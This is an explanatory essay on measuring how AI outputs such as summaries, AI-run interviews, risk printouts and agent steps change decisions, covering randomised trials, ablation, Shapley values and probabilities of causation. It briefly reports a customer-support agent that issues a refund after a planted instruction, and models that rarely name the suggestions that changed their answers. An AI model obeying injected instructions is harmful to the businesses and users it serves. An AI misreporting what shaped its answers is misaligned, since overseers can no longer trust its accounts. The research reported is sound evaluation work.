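An experimenter can find out which part of a summary matters by changing only one fact or phrase. Suppose 200 housing officers each read one version of the family's summary, chosen at random. In one version the family "refused a flat", and in the other it "refused a third-floor flat in a building with no lift". If 40 of 100 officers grant priority after the first version and 65 of 100 after the second, the extra words raised the rate by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.

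Each edit needs its own comparison. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* altered medical details at three places in AI-written discharge instructions, which can reveal only the combined effect of the three changes. (It also measured readers' trust, not their decisions.)

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, edited the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows shoppers. They reversed the judgements, so that a camera that was "easy to use" became "difficult to use", but kept the same features in the same order. Their 278 participants considered buying four products for a friend. For each product they saw the seller's description first, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.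 The researchers defined influence as

directional influence = (rating after the summary − rating before it) × direction

where direction is +1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. The average was 0.64 points for attitude toward the product and 0.61 for intention to buy.

Every participant saw two positive and two negative summaries, so any general drift in the ratings cancels out of these averages. Switching from negative to positive wording therefore changed attitudes by about 1.28 points (twice 0.64) on a scale that spans 4 points.

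The effect depended heavily on direction and order. The figures below are the predicted shifts in attitude for someone with an average earlier rating, calculated from the published regression.

| | AI summary before the reviews | AI summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries may have had more influence partly because the seller's description had already made people favourable, leaving more room for ratings to fall than to rise. Drift in the ratings could also contribute to the difference, because it doesn't cancel within a row of this table. If people grow more critical each time they rate the same product, that would inflate the negative figures and shrink the positive ones.

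Reading the reviews first greatly reduced the AI summary's influence, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, participants moved further toward the reviews. But Wang and colleagues showed everyone the reviews, whereas real shoppers may stop at the summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the AI summaries sometimes influenced them more.

These edits reversed what the customers had supposedly said, so the two versions could not both be accurate. A summary can also influence readers through emphasis, without any false statement. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four publicly debated issues. Some saw no AI summary, and others saw one that emphasised either benefits or harms. Among those who saw a summary, attitudes, intentions and support for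 policies moved toward its position. A product can have both real benefits and real harms. Readers tend to assume that a summary includes whatever matters most, so someone who reads about three harms and no benefits may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the benefits are minor.

Like experiments with planted errors, edited-summary experiments don't show how often a distortion occurs in practice. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a follow-up to Alessa and colleagues' work in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. (The article calls this "32% more likely", but 32 is the gap in percentage points. The relative increase is 62%.)

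The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. If only 1.5% of summaries reversed the tone and the rest had no effect, the average effect over all summaries would be at most half a percentage point. The true average could be larger, because smaller changes in tone may also have an effect.

The direction of the distortion also varies. *Soft Deception by Design* compared AI summaries for 905 hotels with the underlying reviews and found that the summaries were more positive, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. In tests by Alessa and colleagues, the models more often toned down positive product reviews.

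### An official evaluation that mostly measured time

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week pilots in 2024, staff with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Staff with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

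The evaluation also looked at decisions, but its checks could not rule out substantial influence. Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. This check can miss influence because two officers can reach opposite decisions on a close case and both write defensible reasons. The Home Office also compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference. Even with all 429 cases and a 50% success rate, a difference would have had to exceed about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the threshold for a single nationality would have been higher.

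The comparison was not randomised, either. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and it acknowledges that they may not represent the rest. Specialists also read every summary in advance and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilots tested only summaries that had passed a human check.

To find out about over-reliance, the evaluators interviewed 11 users. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, since it did not replace any stage of the process. But Wang and colleagues' shoppers underestimated the influence of AI summaries too. The time saving itself suggests that staff read the transcripts differently, and some probably read less of them. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, similarly describes the tool as an aid that decision-makers can't use to decide a claim. That is a description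 of who decides, which leaves open what they know when they decide. (The same distinction matters for statutes that exempt tools that only summarise information.)

Medical evaluations often have a similar focus. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial with 284 physicians that mainly aims to measure the tool's effect on their mental workload. Such a trial could show that physicians are less tired without showing whether they treat patients differently.

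### When AI conducts the interview

AI can also gather the information a human uses to make a decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment with a recruitment firm hiring customer service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

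| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews raised the offer rate by 1.03 percentage points, or 12%. The standard error is about 0.3 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra hires do not seem to have been worse. A similar share stayed for at least a month, and in a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in productivity.

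The AI didn't recommend any applicants, so it must have influenced decisions in some other way. The transcripts suggest that the interviews differed. AI interviews covered an average of 6.78 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.53 for human interviews. Human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7%. But another 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed.

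Recruiters may also have judged the AI and human interviews differently. They knew which ones the AI had conducted, and they had conducted the human interviews they assessed themselves. They gave AI interviews slightly higher scores (2.01 versus 1.90 out of 3), which could mean that the interviews were better or that recruiters were less strict about interviews they had not conducted.

At the same time, recruiters seem to have relied less on scores from AI interviews. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 4.4 points after an AI one. Recruiters may have distrusted the AI, or they may have learned things in their own interviews that the score did not capture.

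A third possibility is timing. AI interviews took place much sooner after an application, and the firm competes with others for the same applicants. Some may have received an offer because they had not yet taken another job, rather than because of what the interview contained or how the recruiter read it.

### Splitting an effect into paths

Mediation analysis divides a total effect into the parts that travel by different paths. Let M be the record of an interview, and let Y(a, m) be the recruiter's decision when a is the interviewer and m is the record. M(AI) is the record an applicant's AI interview would produce, and M(human) the record their human interview would produce. The total effect is then

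Y(AI, M(AI)) − Y(human, M(human)) = [Y(AI, M(AI)) − Y(AI, M(human))] + [Y(AI, M(human)) − Y(human, M(human))]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which works through the record. The second is the direct effect, which covers everything else, including recruiters' attitudes to AI interviews. Both brackets contain Y(AI, M(human)), the decision a recruiter would make if an AI interview had produced the record of a human one, which was not the case for any applicant in the experiment.

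Random assignment of interviewers is enough to estimate the total effect, but separating the paths requires further assumptions. One is that, among applicants with the same interviewer and the same measured characteristics, nothing unmeasured affects both the record and the offer. Motivation could easily violate this, since a keen applicant might talk about more topics and also do better on the test. Another is that the interviewer does not change anything that affects both the record and the offer. This fails if applicants are calmer after an AI interview and therefore do better on the test.

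A common shortcut multiplies the AI's effect on the record by the association between the record and the decision. AI interviews covered 1.25 more topics, and among applicants with human interviews, each extra topic was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of an offer. The product is 4.5 points, more than four times the total effect. When Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other characteristics, the association fell to 0.7 points per topic and was no longer statistically significant. That lowers the product to 0.9 points, close to the total effect. Neither product is a reliable estimate, because the associations come from a smaller group of applicants with usable transcripts. But the fivefold difference shows how much the result depends on what an analyst controls for.

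A better approach is to randomise both the record and what the recruiter believes about it. Researchers could give transcripts to recruiters who conducted none of the interviews, and label each transcript at random as the work of a human or an AI. The invented offer rates below illustrate possible results.

| | Labelled "human interview" | Labelled "AI interview" |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a human interview | 8.7% | 8.2% |
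| Transcript of an AI interview | 10.7% | 9.7% |

The total effect is 1.0 point (9.7 minus 8.7), but it combines a gain from the transcript with a loss from the label. The size of each depends on which label is held fixed when the transcripts are compared. With the AI label, the better transcript adds 1.5 points and the label subtracts 0.5. With the human label, the transcript adds 2.0 points and the label subtracts 1.0. Both divisions are correct, so a report that attributes a share of an effect to one path should state what was held fixed.

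False labels deceive the recruiters, who might also recognise an AI's style of questioning. Removing the labels would avoid the deception but measure only the transcript's effect. Even the full design would not explain why the transcripts differ. Applicants may behave differently with an AI, and the AI may ask different questions.

### Holding the interview fixed

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of an AI-generated report on recruiters' decisions. The researchers invited 4,323 applicants for technical jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. The software produced a report on each of them, rating their skills and linking to the transcript. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who did not. Both groups of recruiters saw the résumé and an automated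 score of how well it matched the job. Since all these applicants had already completed the interview, the report could not have changed what they said or who took part.

Recruiters who saw the report shortlisted candidates with somewhat lower résumé scores, but 48% of those candidates had at least mid-level ratings on all the skills tested, compared with 23% of the other recruiters' candidates. A hiring manager who did not know which group the candidates came from passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The gap of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so its size is very uncertain. Each recruiter worked either with or without the report, so some of the gap could also reflect differences between recruiters. Two members of the research team are affiliated with micro1, which developed the system.

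Recruiters usually did not open the link to the video and transcript. They relied on the software's account of the interview, so an error in a report would probably have gone unnoticed.

In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for another job to a conventional process or one that began with an AI interview. About 75% of those invited to the interview never completed it. Recruiters could still have considered these 19,133 people but did not. For most applicants, the AI step therefore worked like triage, and the report could not influence the recruiter's decision.

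Candidates shortlisted through the AI process passed the final interview 20.0 points more often than those from the conventional process, with a standard error of 11.8. Subtracting the first experiment's estimate of 17.5 points doesn't reliably isolate the effect of the change in who took part, because the experiments involved different jobs and hiring conditions, and the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 14.5. Separating the paths properly would require a third group in the second experiment, whose members had to complete the AI interview but whose recruiters never saw the reports.

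## Removing or replacing one component of the pipeline

Withholding an AI report from recruiters while keeping the interview behind it is a form of ablation. This means removing or replacing one component of a pipeline and running it again to see what changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a case and hold its facts fixed, along with the instructions and software versions.
2. Delete one component's output, neutralise it (for example, by setting every risk score to the average), or replace it with a different output.
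3. Rerun everything that comes after that component.
4. Compare the final decisions.

Much of the recent work on ablation concerns AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of model calls and tool uses. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, write the change as

ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅])

where τ is the whole run, eᵢ is one step in it, and U scores the outcome. The last term is the score after replacing eᵢ with a baseline and redoing everything that follows. If U is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, ΔU is the step's influence on the decision, just as D(1) − D(0) was the influence of the bail printout. Language models can give different answers on different runs, so each version needs several reruns, and U becomes the share that end in approval.

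The comparison has to use final decisions because influence can fade as it passes through later steps. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent read a coordinated set of slanted comments and passed its conclusion to others. The resulting shift in judgement shrank by 54% over two handoffs when later agents could not see the comments, but it shrank less when every agent could see them. Checking only the first agent would have overstated the effect on the final judgement.

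### What replaces the component

Something usually takes the place of a removed component, even though the symbol ∅ suggests otherwise. If a council deletes the AI summary of a housing application, the officer might see an empty box, the full file or a caseworker's summary. Showing an empty box mostly measures how officers react to a broken screen. A missing risk score can be worse, because some software treats a blank as zero, and so as low risk. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that deleting one stage of a software filter changed far more decisions than fixing its output at a constant value.

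Researchers disagree about whether to delete a step or replace it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) favours deletion when testing steps in a model's reasoning, because substitute text can have effects of its own. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion because it puts the system in a situation it would not meet in normal use. Mahale instead has the same model redo the step.

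Whether to delete the summarising step or redo it depends on the question, as with the baselines for the housing file. Deleting it suits a council that may cancel its summarising software, while redoing it suits an applicant who may have been unlucky with one summary.

If a step always gives the same output, redoing it will show an effect of zero, which Mahale calls "the absence of a measurement". The points formula in Dane County, for example, would return the same score every time, so redoing it would show no effect however closely the judge followed the score.

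More precise calculation would not settle the disagreement. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, the influence of individual training examples on an image classifier. They compared the effects of removing an example and giving it extra weight. The two methods ranked the examples differently even when the researchers calculated both effects exactly.

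### Reruns differ even when nothing has changed

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that suggests rare diseases a patient might have. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that run only after another agent has ranked the diseases, so the removals could not affect the ranking. Yet the share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun produced a new ranking. A reader could mistake this variation for evidence that the agent that writes the explanations was making the diagnoses worse.

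The remedy is to rerun the unchanged pipeline as well. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tests whether parts of an agent's earlier reasoning affect what it does next. The experimenters sampled 16 next actions with those parts and 16 without them, then calculated

distance = 2 × (average difference between the two sets) − (average difference within the first set) − (average difference within the second set)

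Suppose actions from different sets differ by 0.40 on average, while actions within the two sets differ by 0.38 and 0.36. The distance is twice the first number minus the sum of the other two, or 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.40 is ordinary variation. In the experiment, removing reasoning that another model had marked as wasteful changed the next action much less than removing all the earlier reasoning did.

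Random variation also makes it hard to tell which step mattered. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. Shah's software redoes one step at a time and reruns the steps after it. Redoing the harmless lookup therefore gives the agent a new chance to make a better decision, so the lookup appears to have caused the refund.

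Rerunning a step and everything after it can make a useless step look influential. Mahale shows this with a simulated chain of four steps. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 at random, and a later step acts on the result, copying it nine times in ten. The other two steps do nothing. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. In a run where both are 1, the outcome is 1, and rerunning the chain from the retrieval onward lowers it to 0.5 on average. Rerunning it from the useless step before the retrieval also lowers it to 0.5 on average, because the retrieval runs again too.

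Shah picks the latest step at which redoing the work still makes a clear difference. Mahale reuses the original random numbers in the later steps, so they change only if their inputs do. The two methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Mahale argues that both can be right, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while reusing the random numbers finds whose choice made the difference.

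Reusing random numbers also has a flaw, because it can hide a step's effect. In about one run in ten, the acting step reverses the retrieval's result, so the two contributions cancel and the retrieval scores exactly zero even though it directly affected the outcome. A zero from a single run therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

The method is also hard to use with commercial models, whose answers can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. A simpler safeguard is to compare reruns with other reruns instead of with the original run. Restarting Mahale's chain just after the useless step, with that step unchanged, gives an average of 0.5, the same as when the step is changed, so its measured effect is correctly zero. Restarting just after the retrieval gives 0.95, so redoing the retrieval lowers the average outcome by 0.45.

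### Whether a model used a suggestion

A language model that gives the answer a user suggested might have given the same answer without the suggestion, just as a bail judge who agrees with a printout might have made the same decision without seeing it. The model is much easier to test than the judge, because it can answer again with no memory of the suggestion.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) treat such reruns as the reference for whether a suggestion mattered. Each model answered a question once with the suggestion and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model didn't adopt it, or if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They didn't score ties of two out of four, which made up at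 most about 6% of cases.

Agreement was again a poor guide to influence. On one set of questions, a small open model that the researchers had trained gave the suggested answer in 548 scored cases, but the suggestion influenced the answer in only 203 of them (37%).

Zhou and colleagues also asked eleven commercial models 1,708 questions and told them to end by naming any information their answer depended on. Wrong suggestions changed only 0.6% to 5.9% of answers to trivia questions, depending on the model, and 3.1% to 11.8% of answers about common misconceptions. But when a suggestion did change an answer, nine of the models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases, including 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the suggestions that changed its answer, but also 65% of those that made no difference. Asking a model what influenced its answer is therefore not an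 adequate substitute for rerunning it.

Four reruns seem to be enough for questions with short answers. When the researchers simulated drawing a new set of four, 97% to 98% of the classifications stayed the same. Even so, the method has several costs:

- **Extra answers.** One suggestion requires four more answers for every answer checked, and two require eight. If items matter only in combination, the combinations need testing too.
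- **Items that are hard to remove.** Deleting a user's suggestion leaves the question intact, but deleting a tool's result halfway through an agent's work may change the task.
- **Actions that can't be undone.** Liu and Li point out that an agent may already have changed something outside the system, and that a text log may not contain enough information to restore the earlier state.

Deletion can also miss information that influenced the answer if the model could have found the same fact elsewhere (overdetermination). *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) warns that masking a passage may leave the answer unchanged when the document repeats the fact. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion identifies whether a claim came from a supplied source. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deletion scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models.

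### Dividing the credit between two components

The same problem arises when two components of a pipeline do overlapping work. Suppose a council uses triage software (T) to mark urgent applications for housing grants and an AI summary (S) to describe each applicant's needs. It assigns applications at random to four conditions:

| Components in use | Approved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| T alone | 30% |
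| S alone | 30% |
| T and S | 32% |

Removing either T or S alone from the full pipeline lowers approvals from 32% to 30%. One-at-a-time ablation therefore attributes 2 percentage points to each component, or 4 in total, although together they add 12. Either one is usually enough to make an officer notice an urgent need, so adding the other has little effect.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. T adds 10 points if it comes first (from 20% to 30%) and 2 if it comes second (from 30% to 32%):

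Shapley value of T = ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (32 − 30) = 6 points

The calculation for S is the same, so the two values add up to the full 12 points.

If the council assigned the conditions at random, the four approval rates support causal conclusions. The Shapley values add no further causal evidence. They divide a total under rules such as requiring the shares to add up and interchangeable components to get equal shares. Switching off triage would lower approvals by 2 points if the summaries stayed, or by 10 if they had already been removed. Triage's Shapley value of 6 points is the average of these two effects, so the council wouldn't see a 6-point change in either case.

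Three quite different pipelines can also have the same Shapley values:

| How the components combine | Neither | T alone | S alone | Both | Drop from removing either one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 20% | 30% | 30% | 32% | 2 points | 6 points |
| They work independently | 20% | 26% | 26% | 32% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Each needs the other | 20% | 20% | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 6 points |

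In the last row, the effects of removing each component separately add up to 24 points, twice what the pair adds. Shah tested this kind of dependence with a simulated agent whose run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91, while the effects measured by redoing single steps added up to more than that total.

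The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the pipeline into components. Suppose the summariser consists of two modules, one that extracts facts and one that writes them up, and neither has any effect without the other. Counting them separately raises triage's share from 6 points to 7.3 and lowers the summariser's combined share to 4.7, even though every decision stays the same. A vendor could therefore make its summariser look less influential by listing the modules separately.

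The choice of replacement matters here too. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) requires the analyst to specify a default action for each step that is switched off. In the council's case, "neither" might mean that officers read full files in order of arrival. If they would have received caseworkers' summaries instead, the 20% could be quite different, and so could every share.

As *Jevidence* (2026) notes, removing m items one at a time takes m + 1 runs, including the original. Testing every combination takes 2ᵐ. For ten components, that is 11 runs versus 1,024. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling random orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose what information to give a language model, describes one-at-a-time removal as reasonable on a small budget but less accurate.

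### The last component is a person

The council can't rerun a housing officer's decision with the summary removed, because an officer who has read the summary will remember it when the same application comes back. Three common ways around this are giving each version to different people, randomising several components at once in a factorial trial, and showing people the same case again after a delay, with a control group that sees the same version twice.

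Using different people in each condition requires many decisions. If the council collects 500 decisions in each of its four conditions, the 2-point drop from removing triage has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it could easily be noise. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 8,000 decisions in each of the two conditions being compared. The 6-point Shapley value has a smaller standard error, about 2 points, because it uses all four conditions. These figures assume that decisions are independent, which is optimistic if a few officers make most of them.

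Each extra component doubles the number of conditions in a full factorial trial. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment that varied three features of a fictitious sepsis tool: whether it explained its output, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether it required the physician's signature. The experiment used eight groups of 24 to 45 physicians and measured trust and related attitudes rather than treatment decisions. The groups also need a similar mix of people, because experts may benefit less from AI support than non-experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, reported this difference, though the evidence was mixed.

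*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a pipeline ablation with real decision-makers. In the study, 35 medical professionals decided whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each participant handled some cases without AI support, some with a display that organised the patient's information, and some with the same display followed by a risk estimate and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

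| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information versus no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation versus no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation versus information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the middle comparison was statistically significant. The last row measures the recommendation's contribution directly and is consistent with no effect, so the results don't show that the recommendation helped and the information didn't.

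The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before it appeared. Only 21 answers changed after the participant saw the recommendation, 16 to the right answer and 5 to the wrong one. That is a net gain of 11 correct decisions, or about 3 percentage points.

Final answers that participants chose before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers chosen at the same stage with information alone. Some of this gap is an artefact, because a wrong early answer no longer counted as early if someone later corrected it. The recommendations can hardly explain the rest, since participants had not yet seen them. An ablation study with human decision-makers should therefore record whether each person had seen the component before deciding.

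Another approach adds components one by one for the same person. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for diabetes, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with an explanation or another form of support. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar sequence for puzzles. Adding components this way needs fewer people, but it measures their effects in only one order. If the council added triage first and summaries second, it would credit triage with 10 points and summaries with 2. Adding summaries first would swap those numbers.

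Removing an explanation often changes decisions very little. In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found no significant difference in how much advice people accepted, but eye tracking showed that when explanations were displayed, people spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the schedule. A component can therefore reduce how much people check the advice without changing their decisions in a particular test, which might matter when the advice is wrong.

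Evaluators can also remove the human. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that in Everett and colleagues' diagnosis trial, the AI alone scored 87%, and removing the clinicians made no significant difference to the score. The clinicians could still have influenced individual answers, improving some and spoiling others.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A council could solve the memory problem by giving a language model the role of a housing officer, showing it thousands of applications with and without summaries, and erasing the conversation each time. But this would be an ablation of the simulated officer, and the results would apply to real officers only if the model responded to each component as they do.

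In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this question using an earlier experiment with 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The experiment measured how often they relied on the AI across five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty.

The models behaved very differently from people and from one another. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time. In Wang and Hu's main simulation, one model did so 5% of the time, another did so 95% of the time, and a third never relied on the AI at all. A more carefully balanced procedure brought the models closer to the human rates, but even the most accurate model differed from those rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

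The model also got the differences between conditions wrong, and an ablation depends on those differences more than on the overall rates. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, which is worse than the 4.6 points that would result from assuming the subject made no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with people would give an average error of 3.5 points.

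The test covers one task and fairly small or old models, so current ones may do better, but greater ability doesn't guarantee a better imitation of people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that the five models tested made near-optimal decisions and learned differently from humans. A simulated officer that decides better than a tired real one could easily understate automation bias. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes the fidelity of such simulations as an open empirical question. For now, simulated officers are useful for finding faults in the software before a trial, but an institution should not report their responses as its staff's.

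### When staff have grown used to the tool

Even a well-designed trial with real officers may not show what they would have decided if the software had never existed. Suppose the council approved 20% of applications before it introduced triage and summaries, 32% afterwards, and 27% a month after it switched both off. If nothing else changed, the outputs themselves were adding 5 points when they were switched off, and the other 7 reflect habits that staff formed while using them. An auditor who measured only the drop after removal would miss more than half of the software's influence.

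Without the summaries, staff could also do worse than they did before the software arrived. They may have lost practice at reading long files, or the council may have cut the time it allows for each one. Removing the summaries would then show a large effect, but part of it would come from staff having grown dependent on them. The Dane County commissioner's claim that he had learned to guess the missing scores suggests that removal could also show too small an effect, since an officer who has absorbed a tool's rules may keep applying them without it.

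None of the experiments above withdrew a tool that people had relied on for years, so the size of these effects is uncertain. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, which is indirect evidence that habits may persist. But participants in its experiments only had to choose whether to give a treatment, and they probably assumed that the AI had already passed its tests.

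An institution with many offices could learn more by withdrawing the tool from them in random order, months apart, while letting a few keep it. Comparing offices soon after withdrawal would show the immediate effect, and following them for a year would show whether old habits fade or skills return. Measuring the tool's remaining influence after that would require comparable offices that had never used it.

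## Whether the AI output changed one particular decision

The Dane County trial's averages help with the question of whether the printout changed the decision for a particular defendant who got cash bail after the tool recommended it, but they can't settle it. When the tool recommended cash, the judge set cash bail in 51.6% of cases with the printout and 43.3% without it. That is 83 more cash-bail decisions per 1,000 such cases, but the average doesn't identify which defendants were affected. The printout may also have changed more than 83 decisions to cash bail, because it could have moved other defendants from cash bail to a signature bond.

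### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. In the defendant's case, PN is the chance that the judge would have chosen a signature bond without the printout, given that the judge saw the printout and set cash bail.

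Let p₁ be the rate of cash bail with the printout and p₀ the rate without it. If chance determined who got a printout, as in a randomised trial, then

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

The lower limit for Dane County is 1 − 0.433/0.516, or about 16%. At most 433 of the 516 people would have got cash bail without the printout, so the printout must have changed the decision for at least 83 of them. The upper limit is 100%, because 567 of the 1,000 would have got a signature bond without the printout, and all 516 could have been among them.

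Where the answer lies in this range depends on how often a cash recommendation backfired. Let d be the share of these cases in which it turned what would have been cash bail into a signature bond. Then

PN = (p₁ − p₀ + d) / p₁

If the recommendation never backfired, d is zero and PN is 16%. If it backfired in 5% of cases, PN is 26%. For PN to reach 50%, the recommendation would have had to backfire in about 17.5% of cases, or two-fifths of those that would otherwise have ended in cash bail. That rate seems high, but zero may be too low, because the printout also showed the arrestee's criminal history and missed-court score, and a reassuring score could have outweighed the recommendation above it.

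Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists often report 1 − p₀/p₁ as the share of cases attributable to an exposure without stating that this assumes the exposure never prevents the outcome. They also show that the lower limit passes 50% only when the cause more than doubles the rate. Some courts have used this doubling test to apply their standard of proof. The printout multiplied the rate by only 1.19.

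If the printout never backfired, a probability of 16% means that it changed the decision for about one in six of these defendants. It doesn't mean that the printout was 16% of the reason for each decision.

### Sampling error and the details of a case

The 16% comes from only 335 cases with the printout and 344 without it. The usual method for the uncertainty of a ratio gives ln(p₀/p₁) a standard error of

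√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)] = 0.081

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases. The 95% interval for the lower limit then runs from about 2% to 28%. An expert who gave the defendant a single figure of 16% would be assuming both that the printout never backfired and that the trial's rates were exactly right.

Details of the case can narrow the range. Suppose a quarter of these defendants had missed court at least twice, and the trial had produced the following (invented) rates:

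| Defendants | Cash bail with printout | Cash bail without | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court at least twice | 80% | 40% | 50% to 75% |
| Everyone else | 42% | 44% | 0% to 100% |

The overall rates are almost the same as the real ones, but the answer for a defendant who had missed court twice is now much more useful. Even for a defendant whose record is unknown, the range shrinks to 19%–90%, because the two groups limit how the changes could have been distributed. If the drop from 44% to 42% was not due to chance, it would also show that cash recommendations sometimes backfired.

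*Causes of Effects* (2021) derives narrower limits on individual responses by combining such details with a diagram of what affects what. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the analyst knows only part of the diagram.

However, smaller groups make the rates less certain. With about 85 cases on each side, the 50% in the table would have a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 62%. An analyst who tries enough characteristics will also find a striking difference by chance. The details must date from before the judge saw the printout, since the judge's later remarks may reflect it.

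Records of what people do when they are free to choose can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl give the example of a lawsuit over a drug, with made-up data. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which alone puts PN at 12.5% or more. In ordinary use, half of all patients take the drug, and 2 per 1,000 users die, compared with 28 per 1,000 non-users. Non-users who died therefore make up 14 per 1,000 of all patients. Based on the trial, the same number would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all of these deaths, so every user who died would have survived without the drug, and PN is 100%.

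The method is ingenious but fragile. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the range would be 0% to 100%. It might still help a hospital whose doctors, unlike the Dane County judge, can choose whether to open an AI recommendation, if the hospital has both a trial and good logs of ordinary use.

### Causes that make no difference by themselves

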